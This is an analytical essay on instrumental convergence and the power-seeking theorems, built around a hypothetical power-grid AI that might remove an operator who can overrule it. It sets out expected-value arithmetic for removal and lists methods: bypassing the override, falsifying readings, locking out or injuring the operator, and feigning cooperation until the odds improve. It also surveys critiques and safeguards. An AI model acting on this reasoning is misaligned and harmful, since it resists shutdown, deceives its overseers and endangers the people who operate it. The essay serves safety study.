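# Why an AI system might find it useful to remove the people who can overrule it

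## The argument, worked through on an AI that runs a power grid

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some result. Its final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, which may be the job its users gave it. An instrumental goal is one it pursues only because it helps with the final goal. For example, a delivery robot's final goal is to deliver the parcel, and keeping its battery charged is an instrumental goal. The thesis matters for safety because the people who run AI systems can normally stop, overrule or redirect them, and a system stopped halfway does not finish its job. An agent with almost any goal therefore seems to have a reason to prevent the interruption and, under some conditions, to act against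 the person who could order it.

Suppose a utility puts an AI agent in charge of a regional power grid and tells it to supply the region for a year at the least possible cost. The agent plans which power stations run and at what output, when the batteries charge, and which lines come out of service for repair and in what order. It can send commands to the equipment, read the control room's messages and write to the staff. An operator in the control room has the authority and the means to overrule it. Judged on cost alone, would the agent do better if it ended the operator's power over it?

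### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

People had this worry before such systems existed. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they want. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once imagined a program that takes over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

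Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, turned such warnings into a general argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include protecting themselves, protecting their goals from modification and acquiring resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) predicts that a chess-playing robot will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, unless its designers take great care, because it cannot play chess when it is off. The same reasoning applies to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, provided the system takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal.

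*Rational agents have universal drives*, a later post by Omohundro (2013), extends the argument from self-protection to removing the person who can unplug the machine. It responds to the roboticist's usual reassurance that one can always unplug it. If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, blocking a single attempt does little good, so the robot has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. Nothing in its goal counts against killing, since its goal is only about chess.

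The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that certain instrumental values raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom pairs this with a second thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A system clever enough to outwit its operator may therefore still choose to do so, because skill at prediction and planning does not by itself supply any particular concern for people. In the paper's example, a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal, which, according to a footnote, might include human beings. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both theses to a much wider readership.

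### What the operator can do to the agent's plans

The operator's most obvious power is to shut the program down. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if it is still running, so it has a reason to keep running even if its designers did not make it value its own existence.

The operator can also change the goal. Suppose the utility decides after a cold winter that the grid should keep more power stations in reserve, whatever the cost. The agent has a reason to resist, because its future self would run the grid at a higher cost than its current goal favours. Omohundro's chess robot likewise resists being made to care about checkers because it would then play less chess. Bostrom regards keeping the same goal as in a sense more basic than survival for software, because software can copy itself. The grid agent loses nothing if the utility replaces one copy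 with an identical one, but it loses a great deal if a new instruction changes the goal in every copy.

Finally, the operator can take away the agent's resources, for instance by removing a hydroelectric plant from its control, cancelling its permission to switch lines or cutting its computing time. Both writers argue that resources help with almost any goal. Bostrom's extreme case is an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips and goes on acquiring resources afterwards to keep checking the count. This assumes that the agent gives up nothing that matters to it by doing so, and Bostrom adds that agents without easy ways of gaining resources, or with rivals of similar strength, may find the effort not worth making. A grid agent with a year's work to do and a utility watching its accounts is more like these agents than the paperclip maker, so it mainly has reason to keep the plants and permissions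 it already has.

### The premises

Here, "removal" means any act that ends a decision-maker's power over the system, including bypassing, deceiving, locking out or harming that person. The argument that removal would be useful to the grid agent depends on six premises.

1. The agent compares possible actions by how far it expects them to advance its final goal, and the actions it can consider include some that affect the operator.
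2. There is a real chance that the operator will stop the agent, change its goal or withdraw its means before the job is done.
3. If the operator does so, the agent achieves much less of its final goal.
4. Some act open to the agent would end the operator's power, with a good enough chance of success and at a low enough cost.
5. Nothing else that the agent values weighs heavily enough against that act.
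6. No other course, such as persuading the operator, serves the final goal as well.

It follows that removal is the agent's best option. The convergence comes from the first three premises, which don't depend on the agent's final goal and so apply to a chess robot or a medical researcher as much as to a grid manager. The other three depend on the situation and on how people have built and trained the agent, and most of the serious disagreement is about them.

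Even the first premise excludes many programs. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems group at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves its designers set it to search. With more computing power, such a program finds better moves, but it never forms a plan to stop people from unplugging it. The objection also holds for a conventional scheduling program that searches over the output of each generator, because no variable in it stands for the operator and more searching won't add one. But the post also raises the case of algorithms with a wider search space, and the agent in the example is one of these, since it reads messages, writes to staff and can plan around what they will do.

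The premise also assumes that the agent weighs each outcome by its probability. Omohundro expects advanced systems to come close to this, because a system that does not can lose resources for nothing. For example, one that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will spend its money travelling in circles. Bostrom is more cautious, arguing that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it does not expect to meet anyone ready to exploit them. Actual systems may therefore resemble the agent in the example only roughly, and the arithmetic may describe them less exactly than it appears to.

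### The arithmetic of removal

Suppose finishing the programme is worth 100 to the agent and a halted programme is worth nothing. If the agent leaves the operator in place, the operator will halt the programme with probability 0.3. The agent therefore finishes with probability 0.7, which gives an expected value of 0.7 × 100 = 70.

An attempt to remove the operator succeeds with probability q. Whether or not it works, the effort and the time taken from the grid lower the agent's payoff by 5. If the attempt succeeds, the agent finishes the programme, which is worth 100. If it fails, the utility shuts the agent down and the agent gets nothing. The attempt is therefore worth 100q − 5, which exceeds the 70 from leaving the operator alone only if q is above 0.75. If the agent puts q at 0.5, the attempt is worth 45 and the agent would leave the operator alone. If it puts q at 0.9, the attempt is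 worth 85, and the agent should make it if it considers only these payoffs.

Suppose the agent cares about the operator's authority as well as cost. It subtracts 30 for violating that authority, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The attempt is then worth 100q − 35, and the probability of success needed to justify it rises to 1.05. Since no probability can exceed 1, attempting removal is never worthwhile, however capable the agent becomes.

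The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on a real grid. Each stands for a premise. The 0.3 is the probability that the operator interferes (premise 2), and the drop from 100 to 0 is what the agent would lose from interference (premise 3). The success rate q and the deduction of 5 describe the means of removal (premise 4). The 30, which appears only in the second calculation, is whatever else the agent values (premise 5). The 70 is the best the agent can do without removal (premise 6). The first premise has no number because it assumes only that the agent makes the comparison.

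For readers who want to try other values, let V be the worth of the finished programme, p the probability of a halt, c the cost of the attempt and m the cost the agent puts on violating the operator's authority. Removal pays only if

q > 1 − p + (c + m) / V.

A few variations give an idea of how much depends on each quantity.

| Situation | Worth of leaving the operator in place | Removal pays if q exceeds |
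|---|---|---|
| The example as first stated | 70 | 0.75 |
| The operator halts with probability 0.05 | 95 | 1.00, so never |
| The operator halts with probability 0.9 | 10 | 0.15 |
| The agent puts a cost of 30 on violating authority | 70 | 1.05, so never |
| The same cost of 30, but the programme is worth 1,000 | 700 | 0.735 |

The agent's incentive to remove an operator depends on what it expects the operator to do. It has almost no reason to remove someone who almost never intervenes, but if the operator is about to shut it down, it has a reason to try even if it will probably fail. The incentive can therefore rise sharply within an afternoon if the agent reads a message announcing a shutdown.

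The last two rows concern the safeguard, a penalty for violating authority. In the original example, a perfectly reliable removal would be worth 95 against 70, so a penalty of 25 or more is enough to rule it out. But the gain from removal grows with the stakes. When the programme is worth ten times as much and the penalty stays at 30, removal becomes attractive again at a success rate of about 0.74. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names two ways such a safeguard could fail on the scale of humanity as a whole. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", the agent values what it can achieve so highly that the harm no longer counts for enough. Thorstad, a philosopher and a critic of the argument, uses these terms to show how much the argument requires. Misalignment alone is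 not enough, since an AI system that slightly overrates green tea has goals that differ from what people intend but is no danger to anyone.

Designers could also try to make the operator's authority a limit that the agent does not trade against anything, so that the worth of the programme no longer affects its decision. An agent is usually called corrigible if it lets its authorised overseers stop or change it and does not work against them. The grid agent with a penalty of 30 behaves corrigibly in this example, but only because the sum happens to come out that way.

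The example makes two simplifications that favour removing the operator. First, it assumes that removal guarantees the programme runs to its end, whereas a real utility has other shifts, managers and engineers who can open a breaker by hand. A realistic q has to account for all of them, so it is lower. Second, the example treats every halt as a pure loss to the agent. An operator may halt the programme because of something the agent has failed to notice, and an agent that is unsure what its users want can benefit from that judgement.

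### Ways of removing an operator, and of doing without removal

Most ways of removing the operator are nonviolent. The grid agent might send its commands by a route that the control room's override does not reach. It might show the operator false readings that never give cause for a halt, or cancel the operator's login. It might send management a complaint that gets the operator dismissed. The most extreme method is to cause an injury by energising a line while someone is working on it. An agent indifferent to the operator's welfare would compare these methods by their chance of success and the effort and risk involved. Harm to the operator would matter to it only if it made the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by bringing in the police. For software with network access and no body, the nonviolent methods would probably work better. That is somewhat reassuring for the operator, but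 less so for the utility, which may not notice that its override has stopped working.

Deceiving or bypassing the operator does not always amount to removal. If the programme falsifies a reading to hide one bad hour, or sends a single command around the control room, the operator can still halt it the next day. Deception and bypassing become removal when they stop the operator's switch from working or keep the operator from ever seeing a reason to use it. Short of that, they are alternatives to removal, and they carry their own risk, because an operator who discovers a lie is more likely to halt the programme than one who was never lied to.

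People would prefer the agent to use persuasion. If it explains its programme well enough to reduce the probability of a halt from 0.3 to 0.1, leaving the operator in place is worth 90, and removal is then the better choice only if its chance of success is above 0.95. Anything that makes peaceful options easy and effective raises the chance of success that removal needs, even if the agent's goal stays the same.

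An agent that is waiting for a better chance at removal is harder to judge from the outside. Suppose the agent that cares only about cost has a 0.6 chance of a successful removal today. An attempt would be worth 55, which is less than cooperating is worth, so it cooperates. But it expects to have access to more systems in three months, which would raise its chance of success to 0.9 and the value of an attempt to 85. If it sees a one-in-ten risk of a halt in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.9 × 85 = 76.5, which is more than acting now or never acting. For those three months it behaves the same as an agent with no interest in removal. Bostrom makes the general point that an agent that cooperates for instrumental reasons will go on doing so while the situation favours it, and could turn against its overseers at once when the situation changes. Months of good behaviour are therefore weaker evidence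 than they appear, at least for a system that expects its position to improve.

Bargaining works only if the two parties can rely on each other. Suppose the agent offers to keep extra reserve capacity, which lowers the value of its finished programme from 100 to 90. In return, the operator agrees to halt it only in emergencies, which lowers the probability of a halt from 0.3 to 0.1. The bargain is then worth 81 to the agent, compared with 70 without it. But if the agent expects the operator to break the promise and keep halting it with probability 0.3, the bargain is worth only 63, and the agent would do better to refuse.

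### When trade would be worth more than conflict

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein build a theory on this difficulty in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). The paper considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and have what it calls moderate power. People can reliably control a low-power system, while a high-power system could reliably overpower them. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping human control and a good deal to lose by trying. The paper treats relations between these systems and humans as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Humans attack through actions such as shutting a system down or retraining it, and an AI attacks by doing anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are again illustrative.

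| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides get 6,000 in total if both stay peaceful and 2,000 if both attack. But each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only stable outcome is mutual attack. Salib and Goldstein think that present law pushes AI systems and humans toward this outcome. A company owns its AI system, and gains by replacing one that shares forty percent of its goals with one that shares eighty. The system has no legal way to object and can expect governments to side with its owner. A limited attack is of little use to either side, because the other may recover and strike back. An AI that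 killed one chief executive to avoid a shutdown would then face a much larger coalition. The same reasoning applies on a smaller scale to Omohundro's persistent roboticist and to the grid agent, which would still have to deal with the rest of the utility after getting rid of one operator.

Salib and Goldstein find that a promise not to shut AI systems down without need would remove the motive only for some payoffs. With the figures above, humans could give up 1,500 of their 5,000, which would leave an obedient AI with 1,500 (more than the 1,000 it gets from war) and humans with 3,500 (more than the 3,000 they get from leaving it alone). If humans had 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would satisfy both sides. The promise is also hard to believe, because every concession to the AI leaves humans worse off, and they could take it back later.

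Their proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and bring basic claims for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no one to bring a claim. But humans might, for example, trade computing time for a medical discovery. Each side would give up something it values less than what it gets, so a long series of such trades could be worth more than anything either side could seize today. On the payoffs in the table, trade would have to add more than 2,000 to each side's payoff from peace to make peace better than a surprise attack. If trade changed nothing else in the table, attacking would still be the best choice for a side that expected to be attacked, so each side would still need reason to trust the other.

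Trade therefore beats conflict only if each side has something the other wants, a court can enforce the deals, the relationship lasts long enough for small gains to accumulate, and neither side is strong enough to win easily. Salib and Goldstein argue that people would have something to sell for longer than many expect, even to systems that surpass them at every task, because such a system's time could be so valuable that it would gain by leaving lesser work to humans. They also accept that a very powerful system might need nothing from anyone. They chose the payoffs themselves, and they acknowledge that one could model the same situation as a less hostile game. The grid agent is in a poor position to trade because it owns nothing, the utility already has a claim on all its work, and no court would hear its complaint about a broken promise.

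### What the argument leaves out of the agent's mind

The operator appears in the calculations only as a probability of 0.3. The calculations include no term for hatred of the operator or for the agent's wish to live. Salib and Goldstein say explicitly that the danger they describe requires no consciousness, malice or hostility to humans, only behaviour that tends to bring about some states of the world rather than others. Here, saying that an agent "values" or "cares about" something means only that it behaves in this way.

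Some of the language in this literature is misleading. Omohundro compares the chess robot to a paranoid human sociopath, and the word "drive" suggests an urge that the machine struggles to contain. Bostrom objects to the word for that reason, and remarks that nobody would ordinarily speak of a human drive to fill out tax returns, although people with very different aims all have reason to do it. An agent that bears the operator no ill will but gives no weight to the operator's safety will reach the same conclusion as a hostile one. Because the problem is a missing concern rather than hostility, designers can try to add that concern. Omohundro recommends this, together with laws and enforcement like those that restrain people who lack scruples.

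### Useful, chosen, successful

An agent may never choose to remove the people who can overrule it, even if doing so would be useful, and it may fail if it tries. Thorstad's main criticism of Bostrom is that showing something would help with many goals does not show that many agents will pursue it, because agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad with a great deal, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. Thorstad also distinguishes pursuing some power from pursuing enough to permanently disempower humanity, a much stronger claim for which he finds no adequate argument.

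The grid example is compatible with both positions. The first calculation, with its threshold of 0.75, shows Bostrom's thesis at its strongest. In the second, the 30 represents scruples like those of the man who does not rob the bank. Bostrom and Thorstad disagree about whether trained systems will have anything like these scruples, and whether they will be strong enough when the stakes grow. Thorstad is fairly confident about language models. He told GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligent computer with the single aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up its trials. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons. Its reply is evidence that it can recognise the moral consideration when asked about it directly. It is much weaker evidence of what the model would do in the middle of a long task if an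 operator were in its way and nobody raised the question.

An agent can choose to remove the operator and still fail, because it decides using its own estimate of q, its chance of success, while the outcome depends on the true value. If a grid agent puts q at 0.9 when the real figure is 0.1, it will make the attempt and nearly always fail, and the utility will have learned, with little harm done, that the agent makes dangerous choices. Another agent may underestimate q and leave the operator alone for years, although it could have succeeded at any time, so a record without attempts does not establish that the operator is safe.

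The cases below test these links. Two formal models, one of power and one of the value of human judgement, are relevant to whether removing the people who can overrule an AI is useful to it. Experiments with language models are relevant to whether such systems choose to do so. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and the layout of real control rooms are mostly relevant to whether an attempt could succeed.

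## A maze with a shutdown room: what the power-seeking theorems prove

The grid agent calculation covered one agent with one goal, but instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with almost any goal. Testing it mathematically requires a way to consider many goals and count how many favour a given act. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, hoping to clarify a dispute. Some people, including Omohundro and Bostrom, expected highly intelligent agents to seek power whatever their goals, while others suspected them of projecting human instincts onto machines.

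### The model

The model is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a task in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. It has a finite list of states, each a complete description of a situation the agent may be in, and a finite list of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A reward function gives the reward the agent receives for each time step it spends in a state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight later rewards get, and when γ is near 0, little beyond the next step matters. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

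The reward function represents the final goal. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed, vary the reward function, and ask how many reward functions make a given move optimal.

In a small maze, one exit from the starting room leads to a shutdown room, which the agent can never leave. The other leads to a corridor with three doors, each opening into an end room that the agent also can never leave. Suppose the reward per step is 0.6 in the shutdown room, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the three end rooms, and zero in the corridor. With discount factor γ, going straight to shutdown gives a total discounted reward of 0.6 × γ/(1 − γ). The best end room gives a higher reward per step but takes one step longer to reach, so its total is 0.9 × γ²/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, the totals are 5.4 and 7.29, so the optimal policy takes the corridor to the best end room. When γ is 0.5, they are 0.6 and 0.45, so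 the optimal policy shuts down. As γ approaches 1, the one-step delay stops mattering, and the agent in effect heads for the highest long-run average reward.

If the rewards of the four final rooms are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, and the agent is patient enough to ignore the corridor, each room is equally likely to hold the highest reward. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best three times in four, whatever the shape of the distribution. The agent has no built-in preference for staying on, and it usually avoids shutdown only because three of the four rooms let it stay on.

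Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the reward an optimal agent could collect from a state, averaged over reward functions. They leave out the reward for the state where the agent already stands, which it can no longer influence, and rescale the total so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [optimal value from s − reward at s].

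If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the highest of n independent draws averages n/(n + 1). The shutdown room therefore has a power of 1/2 and the corridor a power of 3/4.

In the maze, the move that is more often optimal also leads to more power, but this is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example where one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second move is optimal two times in three because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. The measure can also overstate an agent's power, because it assumes optimal play. Some policy has the reader buying the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win the lottery. An appendix therefore defines a second version of power, which counts only what an agent can achieve with the policies it knows how to find.

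### What "most goals" means

The general theorems count rearrangements of a reward function, so they do not need to assume that an AI system's goal is drawn at random, which is not how anyone builds one. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four final rooms of the maze in 24 ways. The 10 lands on shutdown in six of them and on an end room in the other 18, which is again three in four. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. When they say that an act is optimal for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit at least as many rearrangements favour the act as favour the alternative.

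The paper's example is a slightly richer maze. From the start, the agent can go left or right into one of two regions, with no way back, or end up in a terminal state. Each region has two rooms. The agent can settle in either room on the right, but on the left it can settle in only one and can only pass through the other. The agent can therefore do everything on the right that it can do on the left, under different room names. This is the symmetry condition, which requires the options after one move to contain a relabelled copy of the options after the other. Whenever a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching rooms produces one that makes right strictly better, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. The result holds at every discount rate, provided the agent can reach the two regions only by making those moves.

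Turner and colleagues acknowledge that exact copies of this kind are hard to find, so they prove a second theorem that has weaker requirements but covers only agents that maximise long-run average reward. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the state or loop of states where it ends up. If one set of these states or loops contains a relabelled copy of another set, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. These agents therefore tend not to end up in any one resting state. They may still pass through an ordinary resting state, as when a robot pauses in the middle of a room and then moves on. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so one that is to end up elsewhere must never enter it. In the video game Pac-Man, with a ghost to the player's left and the rest of the maze to the right, most reward functions over the game's states make it optimal to go right, although few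 of them resemble the game's score.

The theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that real tasks seldom meet these conditions and that trained policies are rarely optimal. They also write that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power.

### Agents that are not optimal, and goals that training leaves open

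Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, no longer required the agent to be optimal. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on an adjustable input, such as a reward function. In their Pac-Man example, the player has three possible outcomes: death by ghost, a cherry or an apple. If death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, an optimal player walks into the ghost. Swapping the value of death with that of either fruit keeps the player alive. The three values can be assigned to the outcomes in six ways, and the player dies in the two where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four.

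A procedure is called retargetable if such swaps change its choice. If every setting that leads to death has n different swaps that lead to survival, and no two of the resulting settings are the same, then settings that lead to survival outnumber the others by at least n to one. The procedure doesn't need to be clever. A player that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1 meets the condition, and so does one that picks an outcome at random. A player that always walks into the ghost does not, because it does the same thing in every setting.

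Changing the reward can redirect an agent only if its learning algorithm explores well enough to find the alternatives. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never leaves the first room, whatever the reward. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which has a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will be more retargetable, and speculate that sufficiently capable ones will, for most rewards, produce agents that seek power. They regarded the agents of 2022 as safe in this respect because those agents could not learn the long sequences of actions involved, so this reassurance weakens as training improves.

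In a footnote to the same paper, Turner concedes that it is loose to treat a reward function as a description of a trained agent's goals, and cites his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. On this view, reward is a signal that alters a network during training. The finished network need not pursue it, especially in situations unlike those it trained on. So even if most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that a network trained on a typical reward function will avoid shutdown. The 2022 theorem partly avoids this problem by treating the whole training process as the decision-maker, which takes in a reward and produces behaviour. It is then an empirical question whether swapping rewards would redirect a real training process in the way the theorem requires, and Turner and Tadepalli label their own answer speculation.

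Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address the same gap differently in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Training rules out only some of the goals an agent could have. In the game CoinRun, for instance, an agent is trained with a reward for reaching a coin, which is always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent experiences in training, and when testers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the end. Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal.

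They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Swapping the rewards for states that the agent never visited in training doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data. So if a compatible goal favours shutdown, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state that the agent could reach and keep revisiting produces another compatible goal that favours carrying on. If n such states are available, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This bound is three-quarters for three states, as in the maze, and 99 per cent for 99 states.

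Krakovna and Kramar list the proof's assumptions, some of which matter a great deal. Rewards are never negative, and the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but other rewards repeatedly, which favours continuing to run. The proof excludes an agent that received a small penalty for every step it ran, which would have reason to stop. The agent must also be unable to return from the new situation to any state it met in training, and shutdown must be new to it, so the result does not cover a system whose developers trained it on orders to stop. Finally, the proof assumes that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from the compatible set. Real training may favour some compatible goals heavily over others, and the theorem does not predict which.

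Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built an earlier model, which *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes. An agent divides resources among the regions of a universe over a fixed number of steps, and tries to maximise the sum of the value it places on each region. It is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to do so when the resources would bring it more value elsewhere. If people live in the drained region, this is closer to a theorem about harm than anything in the maze, but the harm comes from the assumption that the agent is indifferent to that region. Thorstad objects that such claims concern how an agent trades one value against another, a familiar subject to which instrumental convergence adds little.

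### From useful to pursued

Thorstad uses the example of a bank he would not rob to separate three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that things such as power would help with many goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would be likely to pursue those things, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Pursuit to that point is very rare among people, partly because most would not even enjoy controlling the world.

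The maze provides a partial defence against Thorstad's objection. An optimal policy does take the power-seeking move, even after accounting for its costs, because the reward function includes everything the agent cares about. An agent with scruples has a reward function that assigns low reward to states where it has robbed the bank. The theorem counts that reward function among the rest, so the objection about scruples doesn't refute it, though it does raise the question of why counting reward functions should matter.

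Thorstad argues that counting the rearranged goals that favour a behaviour mostly doesn't show how likely that behaviour is. Suppose somebody values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the rearrangements that favour crime without making crime any more likely. Likewise, a system that learns its values from large amounts of human material may have very little chance of ending up with most of the rearranged goals. The best available reply is from Krakovna and Kramar, whose rearrangements don't change how the agent behaves in training, so good behaviour in training can't rule them out. This answers the part of Thorstad's objection that appeals to training data, but not the part that appeals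 to how learning generalises. On that second part, the reply depends on assuming that training is equally likely to produce any of the goals that fit the training behaviour.

The count also depends on how finely one describes the world. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can wander through forever but never leave. If nine Dreamland rooms replace the one shutdown room, the small maze has 12 final rooms, and the agent's favourite is in Dreamland three times in four. If the theorem is a guide to behaviour, designers can therefore solve the problem by building a Dreamland. But a sensible agent might regard all the Dreamland rooms as much the same, in which case the number of rooms was never a good guide. The natural response is to count only differences that matter to the agent's goal. Turner and Tadepalli do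 something like this in Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends on which items the player holds, not on the other ways in which thousands of screens differ. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, and a world in which the agent goes on working probably still contains more. But this method requires knowing beforehand which features trained systems care about.

The question about tumours that Thorstad put to GPT-4o comes from Stuart Russell's standard example of a badly specified goal. Russell's superintelligent system reads the medical literature within hours, and within weeks it has given everyone cancer, because that is the quickest way to test millions of compounds. The same failure has occurred on a small scale, when an agent rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks that such cases come from simple systems with hard-coded goals,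 and that language models are much less prone to them because they grasp what people mean. He gives GPT-4o's refusal to infect everyone as an example. In the 2024 paper he also complains that the theorems assume an agent wise enough to overcome humanity, but model it with methods too crude to represent a reason for not doing so.

An AI system could, however, understand what people want without being motivated to act on it, just as a fraudster usually understands the victim's interests rather well. Richard Ngo and colleagues, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), argue that a misaligned system could behave as people prefer only while it expects them to penalise anything else, as it normally would during training. Such a system would give the same answer as GPT-4o, so the answer is little evidence that a system is motivated by what people want. Thorstad accepts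 the distinction between understanding and motivation, but insists that anyone who predicts deficient motivation has to argue for it.

That seems a fair demand, and the theorems do not meet it. Joseph Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad criticises, is sympathetic to the idea that systems which plan strategically towards problematic objectives will by default behave in ways that show incentives to seek power. But in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) he also allows that it may not be very hard to train systems out of unintended power-seeking if people actively try, which evolution did not do when it produced the human appetite for power.

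### What follows if the goal is unknown

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* asks how much one could predict about an agent without knowing anything about its goals. Gallow grants more than most critics do, accepting that a superintelligent agent would have desires and that they would be like a random sample from all possible desires. Each way the world might turn out is assigned a random number for how well it satisfies the agent. The numbers are independent of one another, and their probability distributions are symmetric around the same average. Gallow then asks which act these desires would make rational in a given decision.

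Much of the expected convergence disappears. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, the desires are equally likely to favour either act. If the maze's three doors are replaced with a chute that drops the agent into one of the three end rooms at random, the chance that avoiding shutdown is best falls from three in four to one in two under Gallow's assumptions. The agent had a reason to avoid shutdown only because it could choose a room later.

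Gallow does find that the agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that give it more choices later. It has no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, though these may coincide with having more choices in a particular decision, as survival does in the maze with doors. Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what is worth having from what is worth pursuing, but Gallow's reason is the time and risk involved in pursuing it. Trying to become a billionaire, for example, would take years and probably fail. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that building a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

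These biases can count both for and against removing a person who can overrule the agent. That person may or may not intervene, which leaves something to chance, but so does trying to remove them. Someone who can rewrite the agent's goals threatens its present desires, and this is the clearest reason for conflict on Gallow's list. However, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all. Gallow points out that disempowering people can also close off later choices, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

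Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. In the paper's model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over another, rules out no utility function in advance, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. Tarsney assumes nothing else about the distribution, whereas Gallow assumes that utilities are independent. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

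"Wider" can mean several things, and how strongly power attracts a random agent depends on which one applies.

| What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and more | Is more likely than not to choose it |
| Everything the other offers, with room to spare in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of what the other offers, and more | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
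| A relabelled copy, with room to spare in every direction | Is more likely than not to choose it |

The small maze belongs in the third row, because swapping the two labels makes shutdown one of the end rooms. Tarsney places survival in the first or second row, because a living agent could nearly always get the same result as its own death by doing nothing. He calls this an idealisation. In the grid case, for example, doing nothing may not have the same result as being shut down, because the utility would probably replace an agent it shut down but might leave an idle one in place for weeks.

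An agent will also accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach a position in the second row. But many pairs of positions have no ranking, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves equal chances of the other three. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position gives more power therefore depends on the agent's preferences, which the theory was meant to do without.

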